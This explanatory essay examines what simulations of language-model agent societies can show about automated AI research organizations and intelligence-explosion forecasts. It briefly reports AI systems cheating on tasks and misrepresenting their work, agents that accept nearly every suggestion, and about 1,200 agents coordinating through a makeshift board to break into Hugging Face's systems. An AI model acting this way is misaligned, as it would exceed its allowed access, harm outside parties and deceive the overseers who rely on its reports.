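# What social simulations of language-model agents can and cannot show about automated AI research organizations

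## What are simulated agent societies and automated AI research organizations?

A simulated society is a computer simulation in which many language-model agents, each with an invented identity, share an environment such as a town, a game or a social network, while researchers watch what social patterns arise. An automated AI research organization is a body of many AI agents that together do the research and engineering by which AI systems improve. Simulated societies have existed for several years. Nobody has yet built a complete automated research organization, though AI companies are moving towards one: Anthropic, for instance, put the share of its research and development that AI completes under only high-level human supervision at 26 percent in August 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

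Forecasts of "takeoff", the speed of AI progress once AI does much of the research, depend partly on how much thousands of agents achieve when they work at once. There is little direct evidence on this. Simulated societies have produced results from thousands of agents, but how well those results can substitute for direct evidence depends on what the agents in a simulation do.

### How a language-model agent works

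A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with memory and tools, so that it chooses and carries out actions. On its own, the model only continues the text it is given, keeps no record between calls and changes nothing outside itself. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", which is ordinary computer code that builds the prompt (the text the model receives at each call), reads the answer, calls outside tools, stores the state of the work and starts the next round. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent's behaviour comes from the whole system and its surroundings, so one cannot infer it from the model alone.

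The best-known example is Smallville, a small simulated town that *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) populated with 25 agents. All of them ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each agent began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin's described him as a pharmacy shopkeeper with a wife who teaches at a college and a son who studies music theory. The harness split each description at its semicolons and stored each piece as one of the agent's first memories.

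From then on, whatever an agent perceived or did went into its "memory stream", a time-stamped list of plain English sentences. The list soon outgrew the prompt, so the harness had to select, and it scored every record in three ways. Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the agent last used the record, which leaves about 89 percent after a day. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the record enters the stream: cleaning up a room got a 2, asking a crush out on a date an 8. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the record and the present situation, which the harness computes from numerical representations of the two texts. It rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 and adds them with equal weight:

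score = recency + importance + relevance

The highest-scoring records that fit go into the prompt.

Agents with only raw memories gave shallow answers. When asked which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, the agent Klaus Mueller named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. Park and colleagues therefore added "reflection", which ran whenever the importance scores of recent events summed to more than 150, or two or three times a game day. The model received the agent's 100 latest records, wrote three general questions about them, and drew conclusions that were added to the stream as new records. With reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

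Without a plan, a model that picks only the most plausible action at each moment would have Klaus eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. So the model first planned the day in five to eight chunks, then split these into hours, and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes.

At each time step, the harness gave the language model a written description of what was near the agent and prompted it to choose whether the agent should keep to its plan or react. If the agent reacted, it got a new plan from that moment on. When two agents met, the model wrote their conversation turn by turn, basing each turn on the speaker's own memories. A game server moved the agents around the map, but the model determined how their actions affected objects, so making espresso could fail only if the model wrote that it failed. When an agent was making espresso, the harness prompted the model for the coffee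 machine's new state, and the model changed it from "off" to "brewing coffee".

(Verbs such as "invite" and "remember" are shorthand for all this. Park and colleagues liken their agents to animated Disney characters and claim no genuine agency for them.)

### How Park and colleagues judged the town

"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" measured how believable its characters were, since they were meant for games and for trying out designs of social software. After two game days, the researchers interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories, plans, reactions to sudden events and broader views of others. Then 100 paid evaluators each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of interview answers by believability. One set came from the full agent, three from versions with parts of the memory switched off, and one from a crowdworker who had watched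 the same replay and answered in character.

A rating method related to the one used for chess players turned the ranks into scores. The full agent scored 29.9, the agent without reflection 26.9, and the agent without reflection or planning 25.6. The crowdworkers scored 23.0, and the agent with no access to its memory stream scored 21.2. The crowdworkers were strangers playing a part, and Park and colleagues did not offer them as a ceiling on human performance, so these scores don't show that agents behave more like people than people do. The experiment is good evidence that each component of the harness makes a character more convincing to a viewer. It doesn't show whether a real town would behave like Smallville, because the evaluators had no real town to compare it with.

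Park and colleagues also measured how news and acquaintance spread through the group. At the start, only the agent Isabella Rodriguez knew about the Valentine's Day party she would hold, and only the agent Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and 8 knew about the candidacy. The share of the 300 possible pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Isabella's invitation reached 12 agents, and 5 came to the party. In interviews, three of the seven who stayed away cited other commitments, while the other four expressed interest but had never planned to go.

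Whenever an agent claimed to know about the party or the candidacy, Park and colleagues checked for invention by looking for the conversation in which it had learned this. They found one each time. Of 453 answers about acquaintances, 6 had no basis in the record. These checks compare one piece of the agents' text with another. The agents also made up smaller details. Isabella added that Sam would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed, and one agent said that a neighbour named Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*.

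### From 25 agents to a claimed billion

The number of agents in these simulations grew quickly. Project Sid put up to 1,000 agents into the game Minecraft, and AgentSociety ran more than 10,000 in a simulated city. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) claimed to support up to a million on simulated social media. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) claimed more than a billion by mixing full language models with smaller "distilled" stand-ins.

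Most of this work belongs to an older line of social science, in which researchers built populations of simple artificial agents to see how individual choices add up to segregation, price swings or polarized opinion. Those agents followed rules that the researchers wrote in advance. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) explain in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* that such agents could not hold a conversation or respond to events outside their rules, and that language models removed both limits. Researchers use the new agents in place of people when an experiment on people would be slow, costly or unethical. Van Duijn and colleagues mention studies of inflammatory messages, universal basic income and hurricanes, and advise treating such simulations as sources of hypotheses and as pre-tests for field experiments.

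The other purpose is to demonstrate that a simulation can produce a given social phenomenon at all. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) describes a field still largely occupied with such demonstrations, where results are often judged by eye. It cites a review of 35 such simulations, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), in which 22 relied on believability, as judged by humans or language models, as their main form of validation. Believability is a reasonable goal for an agent, but it does not by itself make the simulated society an accurate model of a human one, still less of a research laboratory.

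### What makes a research organization

Five things define an automated AI research organization, which need not resemble a human institution or give its agents personas. To illustrate them, suppose an agent proposes a change to the training procedure that should let a model reach the same quality with 10% less computing power.

The proposal serves the agents' shared goal of building better AI systems. To test it, the agent has to train models with and without the change, which uses processors that other agents also need. The result can be wrong, since the saving may come from a bug or chance, or may vanish at larger scale. Chan and colleagues warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest training runs. Later work builds on the result, so if other agents adopt the change, any flaw in the result carries over into their experiments. A program can measure the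 trained model's error on data it has not seen and the computing power used to train it, without relying on the agent's report.

That last part makes the work a checkable task, meaning that its result is scored by something other than the agents' own account, such as a test suite (a set of programs that check other programs) or a proof checker. AI research has many clear measures of success, which is one reason Chan and colleagues think it may be automated before most other work. They also note that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, so an agent's own report cannot replace the score. Much research is harder to score than my training example, because no test suite grades decisions such as which research direction to choose.

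Chan and colleagues estimate that once agents reach expert level, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer could have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They do not assume that output would grow in proportion, because extra researchers may duplicate one another's efforts or find too little valuable work that can be done in parallel.

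### Why compare them, and where they differ

Simulated agent societies and automated research organizations both contain many copies of one model, or of a few, that exchange messages and split up work. Both can therefore have problems with duplication and division of labour. Copies of a model also share its faults. In the Smallville simulation, an agent named Isabella accepted nearly every suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Park and colleagues suspected that this came from the training that makes such models polite and cooperative. If the reviewing agents in a research organization had the same habit, they would let faulty results through.

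Agents also behave socially when they work on tasks, so a forecaster who ignored group behaviour altogether would miss something. Van Duijn and colleagues point to AgentVerse, a system in which agents with assigned roles solve problems together. Some agents offered help without being designed to, and some gave way to criticism from the others. Chan and colleagues describe a starker case from 2026, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work on security tests in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

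The two settings nevertheless look quite different side by side.

| | Simulated society | Automated AI research organization |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Human-like conduct, in character | Better AI systems |
| Feedback | Messages from other agents; descriptions of the surroundings | Results of experiments that consume computing power |
| Model used | GPT-3.5 Turbo for Park and colleagues; partly distilled models for Guan and colleagues | The developer's strongest models, with quick replacement by better ones |
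| Length of run | Two game days in Smallville | Months or more; one training run can take three months |
| Measure of success | Believability, or likeness to known human behaviour | Measured capability or efficiency of the resulting system |

Simulated societies differ from automated research organizations in four ways that matter for a forecast: they have no checkable task, they use cheap models, their runs are short, and many of their outcomes are narrated.

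Social simulations lack a task because their purpose doesn't require one. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) explicitly sets task performance aside when it discusses agents as stand-ins for people, and Larooij and Törnberg excluded papers about task completion from their review. A simulation can fully achieve its purpose without measuring work done per agent.

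Simulations use cheap models and short runs mostly because of cost. Park and colleagues spent several real days and thousands of dollars simulating 25 agents for two game days, and they used GPT-3.5 Turbo because the stronger GPT-4 was still invitation-only. Better models might remove some of the failures they saw, such as agents walking into an occupied one-person bathroom, but longer runs might add new ones. Within the two days, as agents learned of more places, some began to have lunch in a bar that was meant for the evening.

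A narrated outcome is a result that exists only in the agents' text, or in a reader's or a model's description of that text. The brewing coffee in Smallville is an example. The headcount at the party is only partly narrated, because the game server tracked where each figure stood. Text is enough for a study of gossip, because the conversation is what is being studied. But if a research agent writes that its change cut the cost of training by ten percent, that claim remains a narrated outcome until someone measures the cost.

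## What would a finding have to show to change a takeoff forecast?

Forecasters calculate the speed of a takeoff with mathematical models. The standard model adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general. It reduces a research organization to a few numbers. A finding about groups of agents can change a forecast by changing one of these numbers or by showing that the equation leaves out something important.

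### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of a developer's AI software, meaning its algorithms, training data and code, but not its processors. Let N be the number of effective researchers, human or artificial, in units of equal skill. Then

growth rate of A = constant × N^λ × A^(−β)

The parallel exponent λ (lambda) is the power to which the number of researchers is raised to give their combined rate of progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers working in parallel make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work.

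The idea-difficulty exponent β describes how strongly progress slows as the software improves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers can't make these discoveries again, so the next improvement takes more work.

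As long as humans do the research, N depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on A, because better software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same processors. It is convenient to measure A in just this way. Software "doubles" when the developer can run twice as many copies of its AI, or when the copies become better by an equally useful amount. On a fixed stock of processors, N is then proportional to A, and A can take its place in the equation:

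growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress continues but slows down. This is usually expressed as the returns ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 when progress accelerates.

Under the equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, that factor is 0.87. If the first doubling takes three months, the second takes about 2.6 and the third about 2.3, and infinitely many doublings take just under two years in total. With λ = 0.3 and the same β, the factor is 1.15, so each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last.

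Software can't improve without limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, therefore assumes a limit and models r as falling by a fixed amount with every doubling, until r reaches zero at that limit.

### The values that forecasters use

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They hold the company's processors constant from then on, and draw four quantities at random from these ranges:

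| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns ratio r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Parallel exponent λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Progress left before the limit, in years at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In about 60 percent of the model's draws, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years do. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

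Their median λ of 0.3 combines two losses. They use 0.6 for the loss from working in parallel, then multiply it by 0.5 because research also needs processors for experiments, and adding researchers does not add processors. (They write λ for the 0.6 alone, but here λ always means the full exponent on the number of researchers.) Other takeoff forecasters have used 0.7 for the loss from parallel work, and treat 0.4 as about the lowest value anyone proposes. Those figures leave out the shortage of processors, so they are comparable to the 0.6, not the 0.3.

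The choice of λ matters a great deal when N jumps. With 1,000 times as many researchers, progress is about 8 times as fast at λ = 0.3, 16 times at 0.4 and 126 times at 0.7. A tenfold speed-up takes about 27 times as many researchers at λ = 0.7, but more than 2,000 times as many at 0.3.

Faster researchers avoid part of this loss, because 30 people may duplicate one another's work but one person thinking 30 times as fast does not duplicate her own. Davidson and Houlden calculate that, in their scenario, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Making each of them 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, since only the shortage of processors limits the gain, and the two effects together multiply it by 15. With a harsher penalty for parallel work of 0.4, the total would fall to about 11, and with a milder one of 0.7 it would rise to about 18. Evidence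 about crowds of agents therefore matters more to forecasters who expect the extra labour to come mainly from more copies than to those who expect it to come from faster ones.

The factor of 15 was one of Davidson and Houlden's estimates for the initial speed-up. Others, drawn from small surveys and an earlier forecast, ranged from 5 to 28, with an outlier of 417 for a much more capable system. They chose a median of 8 to err on the low side. They sampled the initial speed-up independently of λ, so anyone who enters a new λ into their model also has to change the speed-up by hand to avoid losing most of the effect.

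The returns ratio also combines data and judgement. Davidson and Houlden begin with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because experiments will no longer have a growing supply of processors, to 1.7 because researchers will no longer get to work at new hardware scales, and to 1.2 because the easiest gains will be gone by the time full automation arrives. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

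Other estimates also fall on both sides of the threshold. In Tadepalli's survey of the literature, central values of r range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and his own central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between about 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

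These values describe a world in which AI already does all of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks at the present, when AI does only part of it. Its rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening. The values also assume a fixed stock of processors, which makes explosive growth look less likely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also counts the effect of software on research in other sectors, and of higher output on research budgets. In its simulation, full automation of software research with only 5 percent automation elsewhere produces a singularity, meaning growth without bound, within six years. A forecaster can therefore expect explosive growth without believing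 that r for software alone is above 1.

### Why a new value of λ may leave r unchanged

Forecasters estimate r = λ/β directly from past growth, rather than by measuring λ and β separately and dividing. So we usually can't conclude from a low λ that r is also low and progress will not accelerate.

Suppose that software quality has improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew at a steady rate as well. In the growth equation, the growth rate of A can stay constant only if N^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. That requires

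λ × (growth rate of N) = β × (growth rate of A)

and therefore

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of N)

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold, while research staff grew by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.07. This calculation doesn't use the parallel exponent, and past growth would look the same if λ and β were both half as large.

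Suppose a historian of science shows convincingly that λ for human researchers is 0.3, not 0.7 as most people had assumed. The record of past growth hasn't changed, so r stays the same and β must be lower than everyone thought. If researchers got in each other's way that much and still made such steady progress, ideas cannot have been getting harder to find very quickly. Davidson and Houlden defend drawing λ and r separately on the same grounds, and accept that a higher λ then implies a higher β.

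The historian's finding would still shrink the forecast's initial jump from 126-fold to 8-fold for 1,000 times more researchers, and it would make any later acceleration gentler. At r = 1.4, the pace of progress doubles after 5 doublings of software if λ is 0.7, and after about 12 if λ is 0.3. The finding would not change whether progress speeds up or slows down.

The case is different if AI agents have a different λ from humans. The value of β comes from the record of human research and describes how hard the ideas are to find, which doesn't depend on who is looking for them. Take some invented figures. Past growth gives r = 1.4, and λ for human researchers is 0.7, so β is 0.5. If agents then take over with a λ of only 0.3, their returns ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and progress slows down after the initial jump. If they work in parallel better than people do, with a λ of 0.9, r rises to 1.8.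 In general,

r for agents = r from past growth × (λ for agents / λ for humans)

The historical r determines how far λ for agents can fall below the human value before progress stops accelerating. If r is 1.89, the estimate for language models, progress would still accelerate with λ for agents only a little over half the human value. If r is 1.07, Tadepalli's estimate, a shortfall of 7 percent would be enough to stop the acceleration.

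To change a takeoff forecast, a finding has to compare agents with people, or at least show how the agents' output changes with team size. Measuring the effect of team size requires running teams of two or more sizes on the same work. If 100 agents make progress four times as fast as 10 agents, then λ, the exponent relating the rate of progress to team size, is log 4 / log 10, or about 0.6. A single run can't give λ, however many agents take part. Smallville was a single run, and Park and colleagues never measured how a group's output changed with its size.

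Comparing two team sizes also helps distinguish inefficiency from a low λ. If agents spend half their time on messages whatever the team's size, the organization runs at half speed, but λ is unchanged and enlarging the team still raises output by the same proportion. If the time lost to messages grows with the team, λ falls. Anecdotes about agents that chatter or repeat themselves don't show which case applies, and the two cases have quite different consequences for a forecast.

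### Does a thousand weak researchers equal one good one?

N counts researchers in units of equal skill, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. He points out that, under the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

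His own model breaks research into many tasks, all of which are needed. Software progress can let AI do more of these tasks, or do more work per processor on the tasks it can already do. Progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough. If only the output per processor improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress, and if only the range of tasks improves, the same processors have to cover more tasks with no growth in the supply of AI labour. Each kind of improvement has its own returns ratio. The 1.07 above is the ratio for output per processor. For the range of tasks, Tadepalli estimates 3.45, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

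When Tadepalli varies his inputs over their plausible ranges, both ratios exceed 1 in 49 percent of cases, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident that output per processor is the likely bottleneck, because its ratio is the lower one in 80 percent of cases. Knowing exactly how fast output per processor improves would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than all his other inputs together. λ is not among those inputs because it cancels out, as just described. However, he assumes that λ is the same before and after automation, so his calculation cannot represent agents that collaborate better or worse than people.

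The distinction between weak and strong researchers matters for simulations that use cheap models. A thousand copies of a model that cannot debug a training run are no substitute for a few researchers who can. Simulating those copies may still show how they divide up the work they can do, but a forecaster would need a reason to think that stronger models divide up harder work the same way.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

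In the standard model, a low λ makes extra researchers less valuable but never useless, so even at λ = 0.3 a developer with enough of them could reach any pace. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be right. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

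Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, therefore adds a parallelization ceiling, the amount of research effort that can be used productively at once with today's tools. Effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and this ceiling. Better tools raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell's example from AI research is Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate several agents on one project so that it can use more computing power.

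What happens after automation then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it never gets in the way, and the standard result holds.
- If it rises faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than the supply of effort, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, without making it accelerate indefinitely.

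A simple extension of the growth equation reproduces these outcomes. Suppose the ceiling is proportional to A^c, where c measures how much improvements in software help researchers work in parallel. Once the ceiling binds, it replaces N, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λc − β). Progress then accelerates only if c is larger than β/λ, which is 1/r, or about 0.71 at r = 1.4. If c is 1 or more, the ceiling keeps up with N. If c is between 0.71 and 1, the ceiling delays the explosion. Growth is steady when c is at the threshold, and progress slows down when c is below it, even though r is above 1.

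Past growth is a poor guide to c. Trammell thinks human research has usually run short of researchers before it ran short of ways to employ them. If so, the ceiling has rarely limited output, and the historical data used to estimate r contain little information about it. Measurements on small teams have the same weakness, because output could grow from 10 agents to 100 and stop growing at 10,000.

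One source of the ceiling is serial depth, the number of steps that must wait for earlier steps, however many workers there are. Suppose a small team's project takes twelve months, including three for a training run whose result everyone needs. With unlimited researchers and no other obstacles, the other nine months might shrink to almost nothing, but the run would still take three months, so the project could go at most four times as fast. With λ = 0.7 and 1,000 times more researchers, the growth equation would put the whole project at under three days.

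More processors let a developer run more experiments at once, but they don't necessarily shorten the chain. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much this would limit AI research. They mention that developers could get around it by improving an existing model after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same capability with a shorter run. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of the second idea. In a variant of their model, the length of training runs must halve each time the pace of progress doubles, which requires one extra doubling of software. The chance of three years of progress in one year was 57 percent in the variant and 56 percent without it. This suggests that training time matters little only if one extra doubling of software is enough to shorten the runs, which is disputed.

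The other source is coordination. Trammell writes that a million AI researchers are useful only insofar as they avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine their work. He expects AI agents to have advantages here. A new agent can start with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and background information as its colleagues, and it can read their code and experiment logs without years of education. Agents also presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell therefore thinks the change from human to machine research could produce a large one-time rise in the ceiling. But there would still be a ceiling, and a fast-growing population of agents may reach it.

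Identical weights also have a drawback, because the copies share the same biases. Trammell suggests that even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers this a severe limitation of today's systems. But neural networks are easier to alter than brains, so he thinks developers could later remove the limitation, and AI teams might one day be more diverse than human ones. For now, identical weights make agents easy to brief but also make their ideas more alike, and nobody knows which effect is larger in a team of thousands.

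Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the ceiling, and he doesn't claim that it will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. He proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period. The fixed period matters because later ideas are harder to find. If a large team works through the easy ideas in the first hour and then slows down, an observer could mistake the effect of β for a low λ.

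### How far should a finding move a forecast?

Suppose that a forecaster considers only two values of λ for AI researchers, 0.7 and 0.3, and thinks them equally likely. She then reads about a new finding. How far it should move her depends on how probable the finding was under each of the two values. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the finding if λ is high / probability of the finding if λ is low)

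The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, she learns almost nothing about λ from the finding, however striking the finding is.

Suppose a simulation reports that agents in a virtual town took on different roles without being told to. This would be only weak evidence for a high λ. Division of labour helps large groups, but language models have read countless descriptions of towns with bakers and mayors, and would probably produce such roles whether or not they could do research together. If the probability of the finding is 0.8 when λ is high and 0.7 when it is low, the likelihood ratio is 8/7, and a forecaster's belief in the high value would rise from 50 percent to 53.

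In the second case, 100 agents make progress at least ten times as fast as one agent on a research task with an automatic score. The predicted speed-up for such a team is 25 if λ is 0.7 and 4 if λ is 0.3, so this result favors the higher value. It isn't conclusive, because the task may be easier to divide than AI research as a whole. If the result has a probability of 0.6 when λ is high and 0.2 when it is low, the likelihood ratio is 3, and her belief that λ is high rises to 75 percent. This finding was less likely than the first under either value of λ, but it is stronger evidence because a low λ would usually have produced a different result.

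Given the same figures, if no roles had emerged in the town, her belief in the high value would have dropped to 40 percent. If the 100 agents had fallen short of ten times the speed, it would have dropped to 33 percent.

With even odds, the average exponent is 0.5, and the central estimate is that 1,000 times more researchers would produce about 32 times the pace. After the finding about roles, the estimate is 35 times, a difference well within the error of any such forecast. After the scored experiment, it is 63 times.

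Eight independent weak findings, each with a ratio of 8/7, would in principle together provide almost as much evidence as the scored experiment, but eight simulations built on the same language model are not independent. If the model has learned from its training text that towns have bakers and mayors, those roles will appear in all eight simulations, and the last seven reports will add very little to the first.

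## What did the large simulations measure, and what did they only narrate?

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) is a real counterpart to the virtual town whose agents took on roles unprompted. The researchers worked at Altera, a company that wanted to build "digital humans". They ran groups of agents in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up raw materials, craft them into tools and talk by text chat, and tested whether these groups could reach what they called milestones of civilization.

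Some of Project Sid's results come from Minecraft's own records. If an agent mines a diamond, for example, the game adds it to the agent's inventory, whatever the agent writes about it. Other results come from labels that a language model or a keyword search attached to the agents' text.

| Experiment | Agents | Length of run | What the researchers counted | Source of the count or label | Comparison |
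|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 25, later 49 | 30 minutes, later 4 hours | Different items acquired | The game | Agents with parts of their harness removed |
| Tax | 29 | 20 minutes | Share of inventory deposited | The game | A law that could not change; opposing campaigns; simpler agents |
| Roles | 30 | 20 minutes | Role labels, and actions under each label | GPT-4o for the labels, the game for the actions | Agents that did not track one another; villages with other goals |
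| Religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | Agents that had used certain words | Keyword search | None |

The table omits the project's headline figure of more than 1,000 agents because runs of that size produced no results. They overloaded the Minecraft server, and some agents sporadically stopped responding, so the researchers analysed a single run of 500 agents instead.

### What the game counted

Collecting items comes closest to a checkable task. Each agent started with an empty inventory, too far from the others for any contact, and was told to explore and gather items. Items in Minecraft depend on one another. For example, mining gold or diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which needs smelted iron, which in turn needs coal, a furnace and a stone pickaxe. The number of different items collected is therefore a fair measure of technical progress.

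The item counts are solid evidence about single agents. After half an hour, the agents had 17 items on average. Some had fewer than 5, mostly because of where they started, while the best had 30 to 40, about as many as a player with some experience. Agents did worse without the module that compares an action's expected result with its actual one, and agents built on models older than GPT-4o did not reach this level.

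The longer run with 49 agents came close to measuring how output grows with the number of agents. Over four hours the agents together found about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 items, and then the total levelled off. If each agent found at least 17 items, the average for the earlier agents in half an hour, then they made at least 833 finds in total, and more than half of those duplicated another agent's. Some duplication was unavoidable, because every agent had to make its own pickaxe before it could mine anything better.

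On the same assumption, 49 agents found at most 19 times as many different items as one agent, an exponent of no more than 0.75 on the number of agents. I wouldn't use this figure for λ in research. The agents could not divide up the work or learn from one another, and the total may have levelled off because only the hardest items remained, which would be an effect of β. We can calculate even this rough bound only because the game counted items.

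The tax experiment also relied on the game's count of payments. A written constitution required 25 citizens to put 20 percent of their inventory into a community chest each tax season. The experiment ran for five seasons before a change to the constitution and five after. Three more agents campaigned for higher or lower taxes, and an election manager turned the citizens' comments into amendments, on which the citizens voted. Although there were no police, the citizens paid about 20 percent before the change. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the new constitution lowered the rate to between 5 and 10 percent, and payments fell to 9 percent. With pro-tax campaigners, payments rose.

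Ahn and colleagues ran each condition four times and included controls. When they kept the old constitution in force despite the citizens' comments, payments stayed level, so the change in behaviour came from the written rule and not from the campaigning alone. Agents without the modules for social awareness and goals paid more in the second half whichever side had campaigned.

This is good evidence that agents follow a written rule and adjust when it changes, as agents in a large research organization would also need to do. It is weaker evidence of self-government, because the researchers wrote the first constitution, the timetable and the voting procedure. The sample prompt for an anti-tax campaigner also contains the view that the rate "should be around 5-10%", the range the new constitution then adopted. And the share of inventory in the chest does not show whether the village got more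 done under one tax rate than another.

### What a model or a keyword search labelled

All 30 agents in the role experiment started with the same personality, the same goal of creating an efficient village, and the same memories of where to find farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the harness gave the model a summary of what the other agents were doing and prompted it for the agent's current subgoal. After the run, GPT-4o read these subgoals in sets of five and assigned a role to each set. It labeled sets about farming for a stable food supply "farmer" and sets about building an automated farm "engineer", though Ahn and colleagues concede that "farmer" would have fitted the latter too.

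The labels varied across agents, and each agent's label was mostly stable. When the researchers removed the module for tracking other agents, the labels became more uniform and kept changing. Villages with a military goal had scouts and strategists, and villages with an artistic goal had curators and collectors. Each result comes from three runs.

The roles were stable partly because the prompt told the model to keep the same subgoal unless the agent had none or had already achieved it. Agents without the tracking module did not keep their roles, so if they received the same instruction, the prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

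The agents also acted on their roles. According to the game's record of actions, "farmers" gathered seeds and prepared land, "artists" picked flowers, and "guards" crafted fences. But there is no report of whether this division of labor helped, for instance whether 30 specialists produced more food or tools than 30 agents that each did a bit of everything.

The researchers summarized the labels by their entropy, which is zero if all agents have the same role and rises as the roles become more numerous and more evenly spread. Thirty agents spread evenly over six roles have an entropy of 2.6 bits, however well or badly the village is doing.

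The religion was Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Twenty priests started in one village with prompts that made them eager to convert others. An agent counted as a direct convert if it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Agents could move up this scale but not down, so the number of converts could not fall. An agent that told a priest it had no interest in the Spaghetti Monster would have counted as a direct convert. The number of converts was still rising after two hours, but with one run and no comparison condition, this shows only that the words spread.

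In the same run, a language model condensed the agents' goals into 13 themes. One was "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", an error pattern in which agents relied too heavily on one resource. The researchers also tracked keywords such as "eco" and "dance" as cultural "memes". Agents in towns produced more of these memes than agents in the countryside.

Another experiment tested whether 50 agents could tell how likeable the others were. The researchers used the same model prompt to score each agent's true likeability from its personality description and its perceived likeability from the other agents' notes about it. The two scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the social modules and 0.62 without them. This is evidence that an agent's description is still recognizable in other agents' notes after a few hours of conversation, which is a weaker claim than that agents judge each other accurately.

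### Less communication, faster progress

None of the published experiments counted items while agents were interacting. Agents in the item test had no contact with each other, and nobody scored the villages on what they produced. But Altera evidently looked at technical progress in groups as well, because its blog post *What is Project Sid?* says that, at least at the scale considered, efficient technical progress worked best with less communication and strongly goal-driven agents. Agents that were too intent on their own goals failed at collaborative tasks, which required them to change goals along the way. Altera's remedy was to let agents keep their own goals while paying attention to social influence.

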